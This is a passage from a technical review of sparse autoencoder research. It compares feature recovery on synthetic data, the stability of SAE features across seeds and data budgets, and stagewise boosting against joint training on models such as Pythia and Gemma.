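Levine's agenda also specifies an experiment to map where a larger dictionary stops recovering features and starts merging them. Plascencia ran it with 256 random directions in 64 dimensions, grouped into 128 pairs, a chosen share of which are nested. An ordinary feature is active on one input in 32, but a nested child is active on one in 1,024 because its parent must also be active. Active features have strengths between 1 and 2.

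The SAE is a plain ReLU model with the objective above, except that a trained encoder computes the activities. The protocol is 200,000 updates per fit, each using all 262,144 training inputs. The full grid crosses 11 nesting shares, five penalties and three dictionary sizes, giving 165 combinations with 20 random starts each. Plascencia ran ten combinations under this protocol (200 fits), then all 165 with ordinary minibatch training (3,300 fits).

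The protocol defines three outcomes:

- **Recovery:** every true feature has its own atom with a cosine of at least 0.95.
- **Merge:** an active atom lies within 0.05 of a weighted sum of two true features, with a weight of at least 0.1 on each and a cosine of at most 0.9 with either.
- **Split:** at least two active atoms have a cosine of 0.95 or more with the same true feature.

None of the 200 runs recovered the dictionary, and none contained a merge. Only 44 runs matched at least one feature, and all runs together made 215 of 51,200 possible matches (0.4%). Yet reconstruction was nearly perfect, with an error of at most about 0.1% of the inputs' squared length. Plascencia calls this result a diffuse phase. The table gives seven of the ten combinations, each averaged over 20 runs, with the published activity rates converted into numbers of active atoms.

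| Nested pairs | Penalty $\lambda$ | Atoms | Matched features | Median best cosine | Active atoms per input | True features per input |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.01 | 256 | 0.0% | 0.58 | 123 | 8.0 |
| 50% | 0.0001 | 256 | 0.0% | 0.47 | 80 | 6.1 |
| 50% | 0.001 | 256 | 0.1% | 0.57 | 78 | 6.1 |
| 50% | 0.003 | 256 | 0.5% | 0.73 | 115 | 6.1 |
| 50% | 0.01 | 256 | 0.0% | 0.58 | 122 | 6.1 |
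| 100% | 0.01 | 256 | 0.0% | 0.47 | 115 | 4.1 |
| 50% | 0.001 | 512 | 3.6% | 0.71 | 120 | 6.1 |

Across all ten combinations, the share of atoms active on an input was 10 to 28 times the true share. The good reconstruction is less impressive because the active atoms outnumber the 64 dimensions. A dictionary made of the 64 axes and their opposites would reconstruct every input perfectly with half its atoms active, but would contain no information about the true features.

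The number of true features counted as found depends heavily on the threshold. In the best setting for 256 atoms, the median best cosine was 0.73, so more than half of the true features would count as found at the usual threshold of 0.7. Almost none meet the protocol's threshold of 0.95.

Doubling the dictionary from 256 to 512 atoms raised the share of matched features from 0.1% to 3.6%, or from less than one feature per run to about nine. Splits occurred only with the larger dictionary, in 5 of 20 runs. The number of atoms active on an input rose from 78 to 120, although the fraction active fell from 30% to 23%.

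Nesting made little difference. At the largest penalty, the median cosine stayed near 0.58 with up to half of the pairs nested, then fell to 0.47 when all were nested. Nesting may not have caused this decline, because nested children are also 32 times rarer than other features.

Plascencia tested two ordinary explanations for the failure in the setting with the highest median cosine. Doubling the number of updates raised that cosine only from 0.727 to 0.729. Minibatch training reached 0.739 and took about ten minutes instead of ten hours. Minibatch training on the full grid also produced no recoveries or merges in 3,300 fits, and the best combination of settings matched 4.6% of the features. A third of these fits used 128 atoms, so they could not have recovered 256 features.

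### Why training did not merge the nested features

These results do not contradict the merging theorem, which concerns two features and an encoder that always finds the best activities. Plascencia trained an encoder on data with many features active at once. Plascencia lists the encoder, the number of features, the finite sample and the path of training as possible reasons for the difference, but the experiment does not separate their effects or show that training missed the minimum of its own objective.

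Two details of the protocol make merges harder to find. Strengths vary between 1 and 2, so inputs that contain a parent and child at right angles point anywhere from 27° to 63° away from the parent, and no single atom can lie along all of them. A merge is also defined much more strictly than recovery. An atom can match a true feature from 18° away, but it must be within about 3° of the plane of two features to count as their merger. An atom that combined two features with a modest amount of a third would not count.

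The sparsity penalties were also weak. The largest would lower an isolated feature's activity by 0.01, while true strengths are at least 1. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about the effect of stronger penalties.

Changing the sparsity rule can greatly change how many true features an SAE recovers. Korznikov and colleagues built data from 3,200 true features in 100 dimensions, with about 20 active at a time, and gave each SAE the correct dictionary size and L0. When all features were equally frequent, a TopK SAE recovered 99.9% of them. A BatchTopK SAE found only 3 of the 3,200 at a cosine similarity above 0.8, although it explained about 67% of the variance.

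This comparison suggests that Plascencia's data could have been decoded. Levine explains that if the dictionary is known and random, $s$ active features out of $m$ can be recovered exactly once the number of dimensions exceeds a constant times $s\log(m/s)$. For Plascencia's data without nesting, $s\log(m/s)$ is about 28, well below the 64 dimensions available. For Korznikov and colleagues' data it is about 101, slightly above the 100 dimensions available, and the TopK SAE still succeeded.

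The success depended on the features occurring equally often. When Korznikov and colleagues gave the features widely varying frequencies, closer to what researchers see in practice, TopK recovered 43% of them and the BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka SAEs only 7% to 9% (JumpReLU learns a separate activation threshold for each feature). All four explained about 71% of the variance and recovered mainly the most frequent features. A comparison of stagewise and joint fitting has to use the same sparsity rule for both, because changing the rule can matter more than any effect of order seen so far.

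### The matching-pursuit SAE

The SAE in *From Flat to Hierarchical* has no separate encoder. It selects atoms by matching pursuit, where each step works on the residual left by the previous one. Training adjusts the whole dictionary to reduce the error that remains after the last step, so this is not a test of fitting a dictionary in stages.

The design suits conditionally orthogonal features, meaning that features at different levels of a hierarchy are at right angles, but features at the same level may overlap. Once the SAE has subtracted a parent feature, the residual is at right angles to that parent, so an atom for the child alone fits the residual better than an atom that mixes child and parent.

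Suppose "dog" is (1, 0), "labrador" is (0, 1) and the input is (1.6, 1.4). With the true features as atoms, matching pursuit reconstructs the input exactly in two steps. If (1, 1)/√2 replaces the "labrador" atom, matching pursuit selects this mixed atom first, leaving (0.1, −0.1), and then "dog", leaving (0, −0.1), which no positive amount of either atom can reduce. Reconstruction error is therefore lower with the true pair, although a penalty on total activity would be lower with the mixed atom, as in the earlier labrador example.

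The paper tests this on a tree of 20 true features in 20 dimensions. Eleven are parents, and three of the parents have three children each. Each input has exactly one active parent, and 36% of inputs also have one of that parent's children active, for an average of 1.36 active features per input. Feature strengths average 1.5. The experiment varies the correlation between the directions of features at the same level of the tree from 0 to 0.9, and compares the matching-pursuit SAE with three other SAEs.

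| Correlation within a level | ReLU and BatchTopK SAEs | Matryoshka SAE | Matching-pursuit SAE |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Child atoms absorb their parents | Sometimes avoids absorption, but pushes siblings apart | Exact recovery |
| 0.3 | Absorption, with some of the overlap preserved | Inconsistent, and misses the overlap | Exact recovery |
| 0.6 | Part of the overlap preserved | Misses the overlap | Partial recovery |
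| 0.9 | Worse, with some overlap among children preserved | Worse | Keeps the levels apart, but uses one child atom per parent |

At zero correlation, two of the four Matryoshka runs shown in the paper failed to identify which features were active. The ReLU and BatchTopK SAEs identified them correctly but underestimated the parent's activation whenever a child was active, as we would expect from absorption.

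The test is easy in one important respect, because 20 features in 20 dimensions involve no superposition, and at zero correlation the true features are all at right angles. The training conditions also differed, since the three other SAEs had to match an average of 1.36 active features, while the matching-pursuit SAE could continue until its residual was shorter than 0.05 or its set of active features stopped changing.

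The advantage did not carry over to data with many more features than dimensions. On their benchmark of 16,384 features in 768 dimensions, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso found that matching-pursuit SAEs improved reconstruction without learning the true features. They attribute this to noise from superposition. When so many features share so few dimensions, they overlap slightly, and an atom that fits the leftover overlaps can lower the error without matching any feature. Matryoshka SAEs reconstructed the data poorly but recovered the true features best. The SAEs they compared had 4,096 atoms, so none could have recovered every feature.

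Other results for the matching-pursuit SAE come from data without known features. On four pretrained vision models, it explained more variance than ordinary SAEs with the same number of active features. Its error kept falling when the researchers allowed more active features after training, whereas a TopK SAE's error could rise. With paired images and captions, more of its features responded to both. On handwritten digits, Costa and colleagues found that the atoms it selected first tended to look like whole digits and the later ones like pen strokes.

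The atoms are selected from coarse to fine, but they all train together. The tree experiment therefore shows that selecting atoms by residual can change which features a jointly trained dictionary learns. It doesn't test whether training the atoms in stages would also change the features learned.

### When the number of features stops growing

If enlarging a dictionary only adds atoms for features that a smaller one missed, the number of features in use should level off once the dictionary is large enough. Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, using networks with 64 neurons trained to compute parity (whether the number of ones in a group of bits is odd or even). The networks were trained on three such tasks with four bits each, which limits how many meaningful features a network could need.

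They did not count atoms directly. If $p_i$ is feature $i$'s share of all feature activity, their effective number of features is

$$F = \exp\Big(-\sum_i p_i \ln p_i\Big).$$

Four equally active features give $F = 4$. If one feature accounts for 97% of the activity and the other three for 1% each, $F$ is about 1.2.

Bereska and colleagues trained SAEs with 32 to 1,024 atoms, or between half and 16 times the number of neurons. With a sparsity penalty of 0.1 or more, the effective number of features levelled off as the dictionary grew, and a penalty of 10 suppressed the features entirely. With a penalty of 0.01, the number kept growing over the whole range, which they interpret as feature splitting. They compare this to measuring a coastline, which gets longer as the ruler gets shorter.

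The plateau is evidence that strong sparsity can limit how far a larger dictionary subdivides features, but it concerns only the number of features. Two dictionaries can have the same $F$ and no atoms in common, and many rare features can appear without changing $F$ much. The network also learned its own representation of the bits, so the researchers knew roughly how many features to expect but not their directions. The experiment therefore can't show that the features on the plateau were the true ones, or that they stayed the same as the dictionary grew.

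### No direct test of fitting order

As of December 2026, no one appears to have published an experiment that fits dictionaries to the same artificial data both in stages and jointly and compares how many true features each procedure recovers. Gadgil and colleagues compare the two procedures on language models, where the true features are unknown. When the true features are known, the only direct comparisons are small calculations such as the two-feature example.

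Existing experiments suggest opposite predictions for larger dictionaries. Joint training tends to recover the most frequent features, so a second stage might find rarer ones once the first has removed the common ones. But a first stage with too few atoms mixes nested features, as in *Feature Hedging*, and freezing it would preserve the mixture. Later stages might also fit leftover overlaps instead of features, as the matching-pursuit SAE did on the crowded benchmark.

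Researchers could settle this using the existing benchmark of Chanin and Garriga-Alonso. They could train two stages of 2,048 atoms each and compare them with 4,096 atoms trained jointly, using the same sparsity rule, total L0 and training data. An SAE of the benchmark's standard size trains in 15 to 20 minutes on a single GPU, so they could repeat both procedures with many seeds.

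## How much features change when only the seed or the data changes

The baseline for judging any effect of fitting order is how closely reruns of the same procedure agree. Published estimates of the proportion of features two reruns share range from 30% to more than 90%, partly because researchers have varied different things between reruns and used different rules to match features.

### What a rerun has to vary

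Two runs on the same data can differ in their starting weights or in the order of their training batches. Brzozowski and Chung (2026), in *Ablating Archetypes*, point out that stability studies differ in which of these they vary. Paulo and Belrose changed the starting weights and kept the batch order fixed. Tests of archetypal SAEs, which build each atom as a weighted average of representative data points, changed the batch order but started every dictionary from the same atoms.

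Shared starting atoms can explain the stability of archetypal SAEs. When Brzozowski and Chung gave ordinary TopK SAEs the same starting atoms, the average cosine between matched atoms rose from 0.80 to 0.89 on the language model Pythia-160M and from 0.57 to 0.93 on the image model DINOv2. The full archetypal SAEs reached only 0.83 on Pythia-160M and 0.76 on DINOv2.

Agreement between runs at the end of training is better evidence if the runs began far apart. Ordinary TopK SAEs with random starts became more alike during training, reaching an average best cosine of about 0.83 after 50 million tokens. For archetypal SAEs with random starts, it rose from about 0.12 to 0.65 over the same training. An enlarged dictionary, by contrast, begins with the old atoms, so if it still contains them after training, that may be only because they didn't move.

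### Nine runs on the same data

Paulo and Belrose trained two TopK SAEs with 32,768 atoms on the output of a feedforward block in Pythia-160M, using the same 8 billion tokens. The two SAEs shared 42% of their features, counting a feature as shared only if both its encoder and decoder directions matched. SAEs with 131,000 atoms on the larger model Llama 3 8B shared 30%.

They then added seven more seeds on Pythia. On average, about 35% of an SAE's features had no match in any of the other eight SAEs. If every feature had the same 42% chance of reappearing in each run, only about 1% would be missing from all eight, so some features must be much more reproducible than others. The share of features unique to one run fell slowly as they added seeds, and a curve that levels off above zero fitted the decline better than one that approaches zero.

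Many of the unmatched features are still interpretable. One SAE had a feature for abbreviated country names in US Supreme Court citations, and its explanation scored 0.87 out of 1 for predicting where the feature was active. The feature paired with it in the other SAE responded to short fragments inside words, and the cosine similarity between the two was only 0.10. A single run can therefore miss interpretable features, and a feature with a clear explanation may not reappear in another run.

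The SAE's settings also affect the overlap. It fell when Paulo and Belrose used more atoms or allowed more active features, and it rose with longer training. SAEs trained with a sparsity penalty, including ReLU SAEs, shared more features than TopK SAEs. Paulo and Belrose note that earlier studies of ReLU SAEs on GPT-2, including *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning* (Braun, Taylor and colleagues, 2024), found that more than 90% of features were shared across seeds.

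### Stable and unstable features

To measure how reproducible each feature is, Gerasimov and colleagues trained 96 TopK SAEs with different starting weights. Each was trained on activations from the seventh layer of GPT-2, with 16,384 atoms and 64 features kept active. For every feature in one SAE, they counted how many of the other 95 contained an atom whose cosine similarity with it was at least 0.7. The average feature reappeared in about 75% of them.

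A feature counts as stable if it reappears in at least 95% of the other runs and unstable if it reappears in at most 5%. In this setting, about 52% of features were stable and 10% were unstable. The unstable features were active less often, on 0.18% of tokens compared with 0.44% for stable ones, and tended to respond to spelling rather than meaning. The word "substring" appeared in 39% of the automatically written explanations of unstable features and 11% of those of stable features, while "phrase" appeared in 4% and 32%, respectively.

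Unstable features also contribute less to the reconstruction. Gerasimov and colleagues set randomly chosen features to zero and measured the fall in explained variance and the change in GPT-2's prediction loss. They removed four unstable features for every stable one because unstable features are active less often. Based on average frequencies, this removed about 1.6 times as many activations from the unstable group, yet removing the unstable features did much less damage on both measures. Part of the difference may arise because stable features more often have very large activations. The test also averages over all text, so a rare feature could still matter on the few inputs where it is active.

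Stability depends on what the network has learned, not only on how the SAE works. When the researchers repeated the procedure on a GPT-2 with random weights, the share of stable features fell sharply, although automated interpretability scores could still be high.

### Why the published figures differ

The 75% average and the 42% overlap both measure the share of features with a match in another run, but the matching rules differ. Gerasimov and colleagues compare only decoder directions, so they could count a feature with a decoder cosine of 0.75 and an encoder cosine of 0.6 as shared, while Paulo and Belrose would not. One-to-one pairing explains little of the gap, since it barely changed the matched set for GPT-2. The studies also used different models, parts of the network and dictionary sizes, so we can't say how much of the gap comes from the matching rule.

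Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, report a consistency of 0.80 for TopK SAEs on Pythia-160M, which is the average cosine between matched atoms, not a share of features. About 83% of their pairs had a cosine above 0.58, so fewer than 83% would pass a threshold of 0.7. They chose the training settings that gave the highest consistency for each type of SAE. *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (2026) uses the average best cosine, the share of features above 0.7 and the strict rule together, which makes results easier to compare across studies.

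Frequency also mattered in this study. Average similarity rose from 0.51 for the rarest features to 0.96 for the most common. This agrees with the recovery theorem of Peng and colleagues, which covers only common features.

Researchers disagree about which type of SAE is more stable. Song and colleagues found TopK more consistent than ReLU, the reverse of what Paulo and Belrose found. Brzozowski and Chung mention one suggested explanation, that the SAEs had different numbers of dead atoms. The ReLU SAEs of Song and colleagues did have more features that were rarely active, and these lowered their average. The GPT-2 results favour ReLU, but at a cost in explained variance:

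| SAE on GPT-2, 16,384 atoms | Active features | Explained variance | Unstable | Stable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with sparsity penalty | 62 | 83.3% | 0.3% | 81.0% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 88.4% | 3.4% | 62.0% |
| TopK | 32 | 86.2% | 5.3% | 61.9% |
| TopK | 64 | 89.2% | 9.8% | 52.2% |
| TopK | 80 | 90.2% | 11.8% | 49.9% |

In the table's TopK rows, a tighter limit on active features goes with higher stability, so a test of fitting order has to control the number of active features. A boosted SAE with two stages of 32 active features each has the same total as one joint SAE with 64, but each stage has the tighter limit. Its stability score could therefore partly measure the effect of sparsity.

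The effect of dictionary size is less consistent. When Gerasimov and colleagues increased the number of atoms from 16,384 to 65,536, the unstable share at layer 7 fell from 8% to 5% on GPT-2 but rose from 6% to 47% on Pythia-160M.

Some of the disagreement between runs comes from the design of the SAE. An ordinary SAE learns each feature's encoder weights $w$ and atom $d$ separately. If an input is $a\,d$ and only this feature is active, the reconstruction without biases is $a(w \cdot d)\,d$, which is exact only if $w \cdot d = 1$. *Aligned Training* (Brzozowski and Chung, 2026) imposes this condition on every feature. On Gemma-2-2B, the atoms from different seeds were more similar throughout training and reconstruction also improved, so making a dictionary more reproducible does not always worsen reconstruction.

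### When less data should give the same features

Changing the amount of data tests reproducibility in another way. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, prove that an SAE trained on a random fraction of the activations will eventually learn the same features as one trained on all of them. The fraction stays fixed while the total amount of data grows, and the theorem needs four assumptions:

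- Both runs use the same architecture, preprocessing and loss.
- For both samples, the average loss approaches the loss on unlimited data, uniformly over all possible weights.
- Training comes arbitrarily close to the lowest loss on its own sample.
- All SAEs with the lowest possible loss on unlimited data have the same features, and clearly different features give a clearly higher loss.

The proof is short. Let $R$ be the loss on unlimited data and $\hat R$ the loss on the sample. Let $a$ be the largest difference between the two over all weights, and let $\eta$ be the amount by which training misses the sample's lowest loss. If $\hat\theta$ are the trained weights and $\theta^*$ the best weights for unlimited data, then

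$$R(\hat\theta) \le \hat R(\hat\theta) + a \le \hat R(\theta^*) + \eta + a \le R(\theta^*) + \eta + 2a.$$

As $a$ and $\eta$ shrink to zero, both SAEs approach the lowest possible loss, and the fourth assumption then gives them the same features.

The same argument applies to two runs that use all the data but start from different seeds. Such runs still learn different features after 8 billion tokens, so the third or fourth assumption probably fails in practice. Either training stops in different local minima, or different dictionaries fit about equally well.

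### Reconstruction settles before the features do

Ghosh and colleagues compared SAEs trained on 5, 25 and 50 million tokens with a reference trained on 500 million. They used the same strict matching rule as Paulo and Belrose. The table gives the share of features that matched the reference.

| Model and SAE | 5M tokens | 25M tokens | 50M tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B, BatchTopK | 2.2% | 16.9% | 28.9% |
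| Gemma-2-2B, ReLU | 28.4% | 41.1% | 47.3% |
| Qwen3-8B, BatchTopK | 1.1% | 8.8% | 18.2% |
| Qwen3-8B, ReLU | 18.6% | 25.2% | 29.5% |
| Pythia-160M, BatchTopK | 1.7% | 8.4% | 14.9% |
| Pythia-160M, ReLU | 23.5% | 29.1% | 32.2% |

Reconstruction came close to the reference much sooner. One measure is the share of the model's predictive performance that remains when the reconstruction replaces the activation. For BatchTopK SAEs on Gemma-2-2B, this share was on average 0.7 percentage points below the reference at 5 million tokens and 0.2 points below at 50 million. An SAE can therefore reconstruct activations almost as well as the reference while sharing 2% of its features by the strict rule.

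Many features outside the 2% still had a recognisable counterpart, though the two did not point in nearly the same direction. At 5 million tokens, 67% of features had the same partner whether they were matched by encoder or by decoder, but the average decoder cosine was only 0.45.

We should not expect the match rate to reach 100% with more data. In Paulo and Belrose's experiments, two fully trained SAEs with different seeds shared only 30% to 42% of their features, so 29% could already be close to the maximum. The runs compared here also probably began from the same weights. In two of three published examples from Gemma-2-2B, the matched features have the same index number in both SAEs, which would be very unlikely by chance among thousands of atoms. If the runs did share starting weights, independent runs would agree less than the table suggests.

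It is also unclear how much of the improvement comes from extra data, because the SAEs with less data may have trained for fewer steps. Ghosh and colleagues state that all budgets use the same number of training steps, but also that each selected activation is used only once. At 2,048 activations per batch, 5 million tokens fill about 2,400 batches and 500 million fill about 244,000.

*Timescale Separation in Sparse Dictionary Learning* (Liu) suggests that training length alone can have a large effect on how similar dictionaries from different seeds are. On a small transformer trained on arithmetic modulo 113, reconstruction error levelled off within 20 passes over the data, but dictionaries from different seeds were then no more similar than random ones. Their similarity kept rising for more than 1,000 passes, to an average best cosine of 0.73, or 2.44 times the chance level.

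Training longer removes only some of the disagreement. When Gerasimov and colleagues increased training from 10 million to 10 billion tokens, the share of unstable features fell at first, then levelled off at about 8%.

In stagewise fitting, this delay means that researchers who end the first stage when its reconstruction error levels off may freeze atoms that would have become more reproducible with further training. Joint training with the same total budget would keep updating those atoms. A fair comparison therefore has to report how long each stage was trained, because stopping the first stage early could look like an effect of order.

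High similarity early in training can also be misleading. In Liu's experiment, restarting dead atoms raised the average best cosine to 0.89 after 10 passes, but the average later fell below the value for SAEs without restarts. The restarted atoms may have matched across runs because both runs took their new directions from the same poorly reconstructed inputs.

The choice of data can change an SAE even when the amount stays the same. Ghosh and colleagues compared random samples of activations with samples of activations that lie far apart. The spread-out samples gave worse reconstruction but higher automated interpretability scores in 79% of comparisons. Their activation vectors were also longer, by 29% on average for 5 million tokens from Gemma-2-2B, so the SAE was learning from a different distribution.

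### Arbitrary features or different bases

Paulo and Belrose conclude that an SAE gives a useful way to divide up activations but not a list of the features the model uses. Gerasimov and colleagues think much of the disagreement between runs arises because they find the same low-dimensional subspace but describe it with different atoms, as dictionaries A and B did in the example of the plane.

Their direct evidence is that the main directions of one run's unstable atoms capture the unstable atoms of other runs almost as well as they capture its own. However, the subspaces are large enough to overlap heavily by chance, which weakens this evidence. In a more convincing test, they trained a linear classifier to tell one run's unstable atoms from its other atoms, then applied it to another run. For atoms that never reappeared, its F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was about 0.73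 in both runs. Labelling every atom unstable would score below 0.2. Unstable atoms therefore lie in a similar region of the space in every run, although this doesn't show that one run's unstable atoms can replace another's.

Even when runs agree on the subspace, one basis for it may still be correct. In the artificial data with 20 true features in a plane, Gerasimov and colleagues selected inputs on which exactly one unstable feature was active, added that feature's contribution back to the residual, and clustered the results. The cluster centres were closer to the true features than the SAE's own atoms were, so the data contained information about the correct directions that the SAE had missed. The method requires the number of true features in advance, and retraining the encoder around the new atoms did not improve explained variance.

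Runs can also disagree because the dictionary is the wrong size. When Song and colleagues gave TopK SAEs 160 atoms for 80 true features, the average cosine was 0.95 with the true features but only 0.77 between runs, because each true feature had several good candidates and the runs chose different ones. With 80 atoms for 800 true features, the two figures fell to 0.75 and 0.60, because no run had enough atoms for all the features. If runs on a real model differ only because each finds a different subset of a large set of features, then features unique to one run should disappear as researchers add more runs. Paulo and Belrose's curve levels off, which is evidence that this isn't the whole explanation, but nine runs are too few to settle the matter.

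Features that recur across runs can support a good dictionary. Gerasimov and colleagues collected the atoms of several SAEs, removed near-duplicates, and initialized a new SAE with the 16,384 that recurred most often. After about 2 million tokens of further training, it explained nearly as much variance as an ordinary SAE. An SAE initialized with the least reproducible atoms did worse than a randomly initialized one trained for the same time.

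During this further training, some of the reproducible atoms drifted towards directions that fewer runs find. Those directions must help reconstruction, so they are not just noise. Stagewise fitting would prevent the drift by freezing the pooled atoms, but might lose some of the improvement in reconstruction.

About half of the features in the GPT-2 SAEs reappear almost every time, and they account for most of the reconstruction, so the evidence does not support calling all SAE features arbitrary. Different bases for a shared subspace plausibly explain many unstable features, but Gerasimov and colleagues acknowledge that they have not shown this for every one. Features with matching directions may still function differently, so *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* (2026) recommends also testing whether removing each feature of a matched pair has the same effect on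 the model's output.

Stable features are a better test of whether fitting order matters than total overlap is. If order has no effect, a feature that appears in at least 95% of joint runs should also appear in nearly every stagewise dictionary trained on the same data. If many of these features were missing, that would be evidence that order matters. The absence of an unstable feature would show little, because most joint reruns lack it too.

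## Stagewise and joint fitting compared on language models

Gadgil and colleagues ran the most direct comparison of stagewise and joint fitting on language models. They fitted eight SAEs in sequence by boosting and compared them with one "expanded" SAE that had as many atoms as all eight together. The boosted dictionaries reconstructed activations better, and their atoms appeared more reproducible across runs. But Gadgil and colleagues did not match boosted atoms against expanded ones, so we don't know whether the two procedures found the same features.

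### Eight SAEs in sequence against one large SAE

The experiment used ReLU SAEs on GELU-1L (a one-layer model with 512-dimensional activations), TopK SAEs on Pythia-160M and JumpReLU SAEs on Gemma-2-2B. Each stage had about 16,000 atoms, so a boosted dictionary had about 130,000. The researchers trained on 800 million tokens and chose settings that let a single stage explain about 90% of the variance. They gave the expanded SAE roughly the same L0 as the boosted one and ran each procedure five times.

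A short proof justifies comparing eight dictionaries with one. Let SAE $j$ have decoder matrix $D_j$, activities $f_j$ and bias $b_j$, and let $\alpha_j$ be the weight of its output in the sum. Then

$$\sum_{j=1}^{J}\alpha_j\,(D_j f_j + b_j) = \begin{bmatrix} D_1 & \cdots & D_J\end{bmatrix}\begin{bmatrix}\alpha_1 f_1\\ \vdots\\ \alpha_J f_J\end{bmatrix} + \sum_{j=1}^{J}\alpha_j b_j.$$

The right-hand side is the output of a single decoder that contains every atom. Boosting sets each $\alpha_j$ to 1. Gadgil and colleagues also tested naive bagging, which trains eight SAEs on the original activations from different seeds and averages their outputs, so each $\alpha_j$ is 1/8. Averaging $J$ independent reconstructions reduces the seed-dependent part of the error by a factor of $J$. They derive their error bound for boosting by assuming that enough stages will bring the training error below a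 fixed level, which is close to assuming the result.

The table gives averages over the five runs. Stability is the average best cosine similarity between an atom and any atom from the other four runs. The interpretability score measures how well automatically written explanations predict when features are active.

| Model | Procedure | Explained variance | Stability | Interpretability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
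| GELU-1L | Single stage | 0.875 | 0.705 | 0.690 |
| GELU-1L | Expanded | 0.946 | 0.372 | 0.714 |
| GELU-1L | Bagging | 0.895 | 0.745 | 0.738 |
| GELU-1L | Boosting | 0.961 | 0.707 | 0.863 |
| Pythia-160M | Single stage | 0.906 | 0.677 | 0.840 |
| Pythia-160M | Expanded | 0.987 | 0.204 | 0.852 |
| Pythia-160M | Bagging | 0.929 | 0.731 | 0.857 |
| Pythia-160M | Boosting | 0.998 | 0.680 | 0.852 |
| Gemma-2-2B | Single stage | 0.920 | 0.581 | 0.803 |
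| Gemma-2-2B | Expanded | 0.948 | 0.268 | 0.805 |
| Gemma-2-2B | Bagging | 0.974 | 0.633 | 0.799 |
| Gemma-2-2B | Boosting | 0.995 | 0.583 | 0.814 |

On Gemma-2-2B, boosting left 0.5% of the variance unexplained, while the expanded SAE left 5.2%. Fitting order is only one possible reason, because the proof covers the decoders and not the encoders. With encoder weights $W_2$ and bias $c_2$, the activities in stage two of a boosted SAE are

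$$f_2 = \sigma\big(W_2(x - D_1 f_1 - b_1) + c_2\big).$$

The term $D_1 f_1$ removes the contribution of the active stage-one atoms before stage two encodes the activation, so overlap with those atoms causes less interference. The expanded SAE, by contrast, computes all its activities from $x$ in one pass. Some of the improvement could therefore come from encoding in eight steps, even if the atoms were no better.

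The expanded SAE on Gemma-2-2B may also be a weak baseline. Bagging, which doesn't fit residuals, explained more variance than the expanded SAE, though it also had more active features. Boosting took about 125 hours on one GPU for this model, compared with 60 hours for the expanded SAE.

### What the stability scores measure

Gadgil and colleagues conclude that a larger SAE can learn unreliable features and that boosting is a good alternative when reliability matters. The boosted SAEs have a much higher stability score than the expanded SAEs on all three models. But boosting raises the score of a single stage by only 0.002 or 0.003, so the gap comes almost entirely from the low scores of the expanded SAEs.

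Even boosting's small gain over a single stage may arise because atoms score higher when they have more candidate matches. A bagged dictionary contains ordinary single-stage SAEs, so its atoms are no more reproducible than those of a single SAE. It still scores 0.633 on Gemma-2-2B, compared with 0.581 for a single SAE, because each atom can be matched against 32 other SAEs instead of four. Boosted atoms have as many candidates as bagged ones but score only 0.583, so they appear slightly less reproducible than single-stage atoms when the candidate pools are the same size.

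The expanded SAE on Pythia-160M scored 0.204, which is close to chance. A random direction would have a best cosine of about 0.17 among about 516,000 candidates in 768 dimensions. The SAE would score about the same if 7% of its atoms were as reproducible as the boosted ones and the rest were random. Many of its atoms may have stayed near their random starting directions, but Gadgil and colleagues do not report how many were dead. The expanded SAEs did better relative to chance on Gemma-2-2B and GELU-1L, where the chance levels are about 0.10 and 0.21.

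The matched L0 is a likely explanation. Each boosted stage on Pythia-160M keeps 128 features active, so eight stages can have 1,024 active features for an activation with only 768 entries. An expanded SAE with this many active features can reconstruct activations well with many different dictionaries, so training does little to determine which directions it learns. Similarly, on Plascencia's artificial data, reconstruction was good but there was almost no recovery when active atoms outnumbered dimensions. The explanation also fits Paulo and Belrose's finding that larger and less sparse SAEs overlap less between seeds.

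Boosting avoids much of this problem because each stage has its own limit of 128. The experiment therefore compares eight moderately sparse problems with one very dense problem. Matching total L0 is reasonable for comparing reconstruction, but this difference in density, rather than the order of fitting, could explain a difference in stability. A joint SAE with eight groups of atoms, each limited to 128 active features, would be a better control.

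Repeated atoms could also raise the boosted score. Suppose a stage-one atom ranks 129th on some input. TopK sets its activation to zero, so its contribution stays in the residual, and stage two can reduce the error by learning a copy of it. If all eight stages learned the same 16,000 atoms, the stability score would be no lower than for one stage, because the score allows many atoms to share a match. One-to-one matching between runs would not fully solve this, since eight copies in one run could pair with eight copies in another. Researchers would also have to compare the stages within each run.

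The scores show that later stages are not learning arbitrary directions. Each later stage trains on a residual that depends on the seeds of earlier stages, yet the average score over all eight stages is about the same as for a single SAE. If the stage-one atoms gain no more from the larger pool than bagged atoms do, the later stages on Gemma-2-2B must average about 0.58 as well. The scores don't show that stagewise fitting is more reproducible than joint training.

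### Broad features and narrow features

Gadgil and colleagues report that early stages learn broad features and later stages learn narrower ones. On Pythia-160M, their example from the first SAE responds to programming concepts, while the one from the last SAE responds to terms such as "syntax error" and "Java". They show one pair of features per model, and not every pair fits this pattern. On GELU-1L, the first SAE's example responds to the word "where" and the last SAE's responds to technical terms and symbols in equations, which is arguably the broader category. Measuring how often the features in each stage are active would test the claim better.

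The concept-detection results give the claim some indirect support. The task was to classify a text, for example by the sentiment of a product review, the topic of a news article or the programming language of some code, using only the activity of one feature. On Pythia-70M, bagging usually did better than boosting with one feature, but boosting did better on all four tasks when the classifier could use two. We would expect this if boosting divided a concept among several narrow features.

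The difference between boosting and the expanded SAE was small. With one feature, boosting had higher average accuracy in eight of twelve comparisons across Pythia-70M, Pythia-160M and Gemma-2-2B, the expanded SAE had higher average accuracy in three, and they tied in one. The confidence intervals overlapped in most cases. With five features on Pythia-70M, boosting was more accurate on all four tasks, but by less than one percentage point on each.

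Boosting did better at removing bias. For this test, the researchers trained a classifier to predict a person's profession from a biography, using data in which profession and gender were linked (for example, only male professors and female nurses). They then set the 20 features most related to gender to zero and tested the classifier on balanced data. The score is

$$\frac{A_{\text{ablated}} - A_{\text{biased}}}{A_{\text{balanced}} - A_{\text{biased}}},$$

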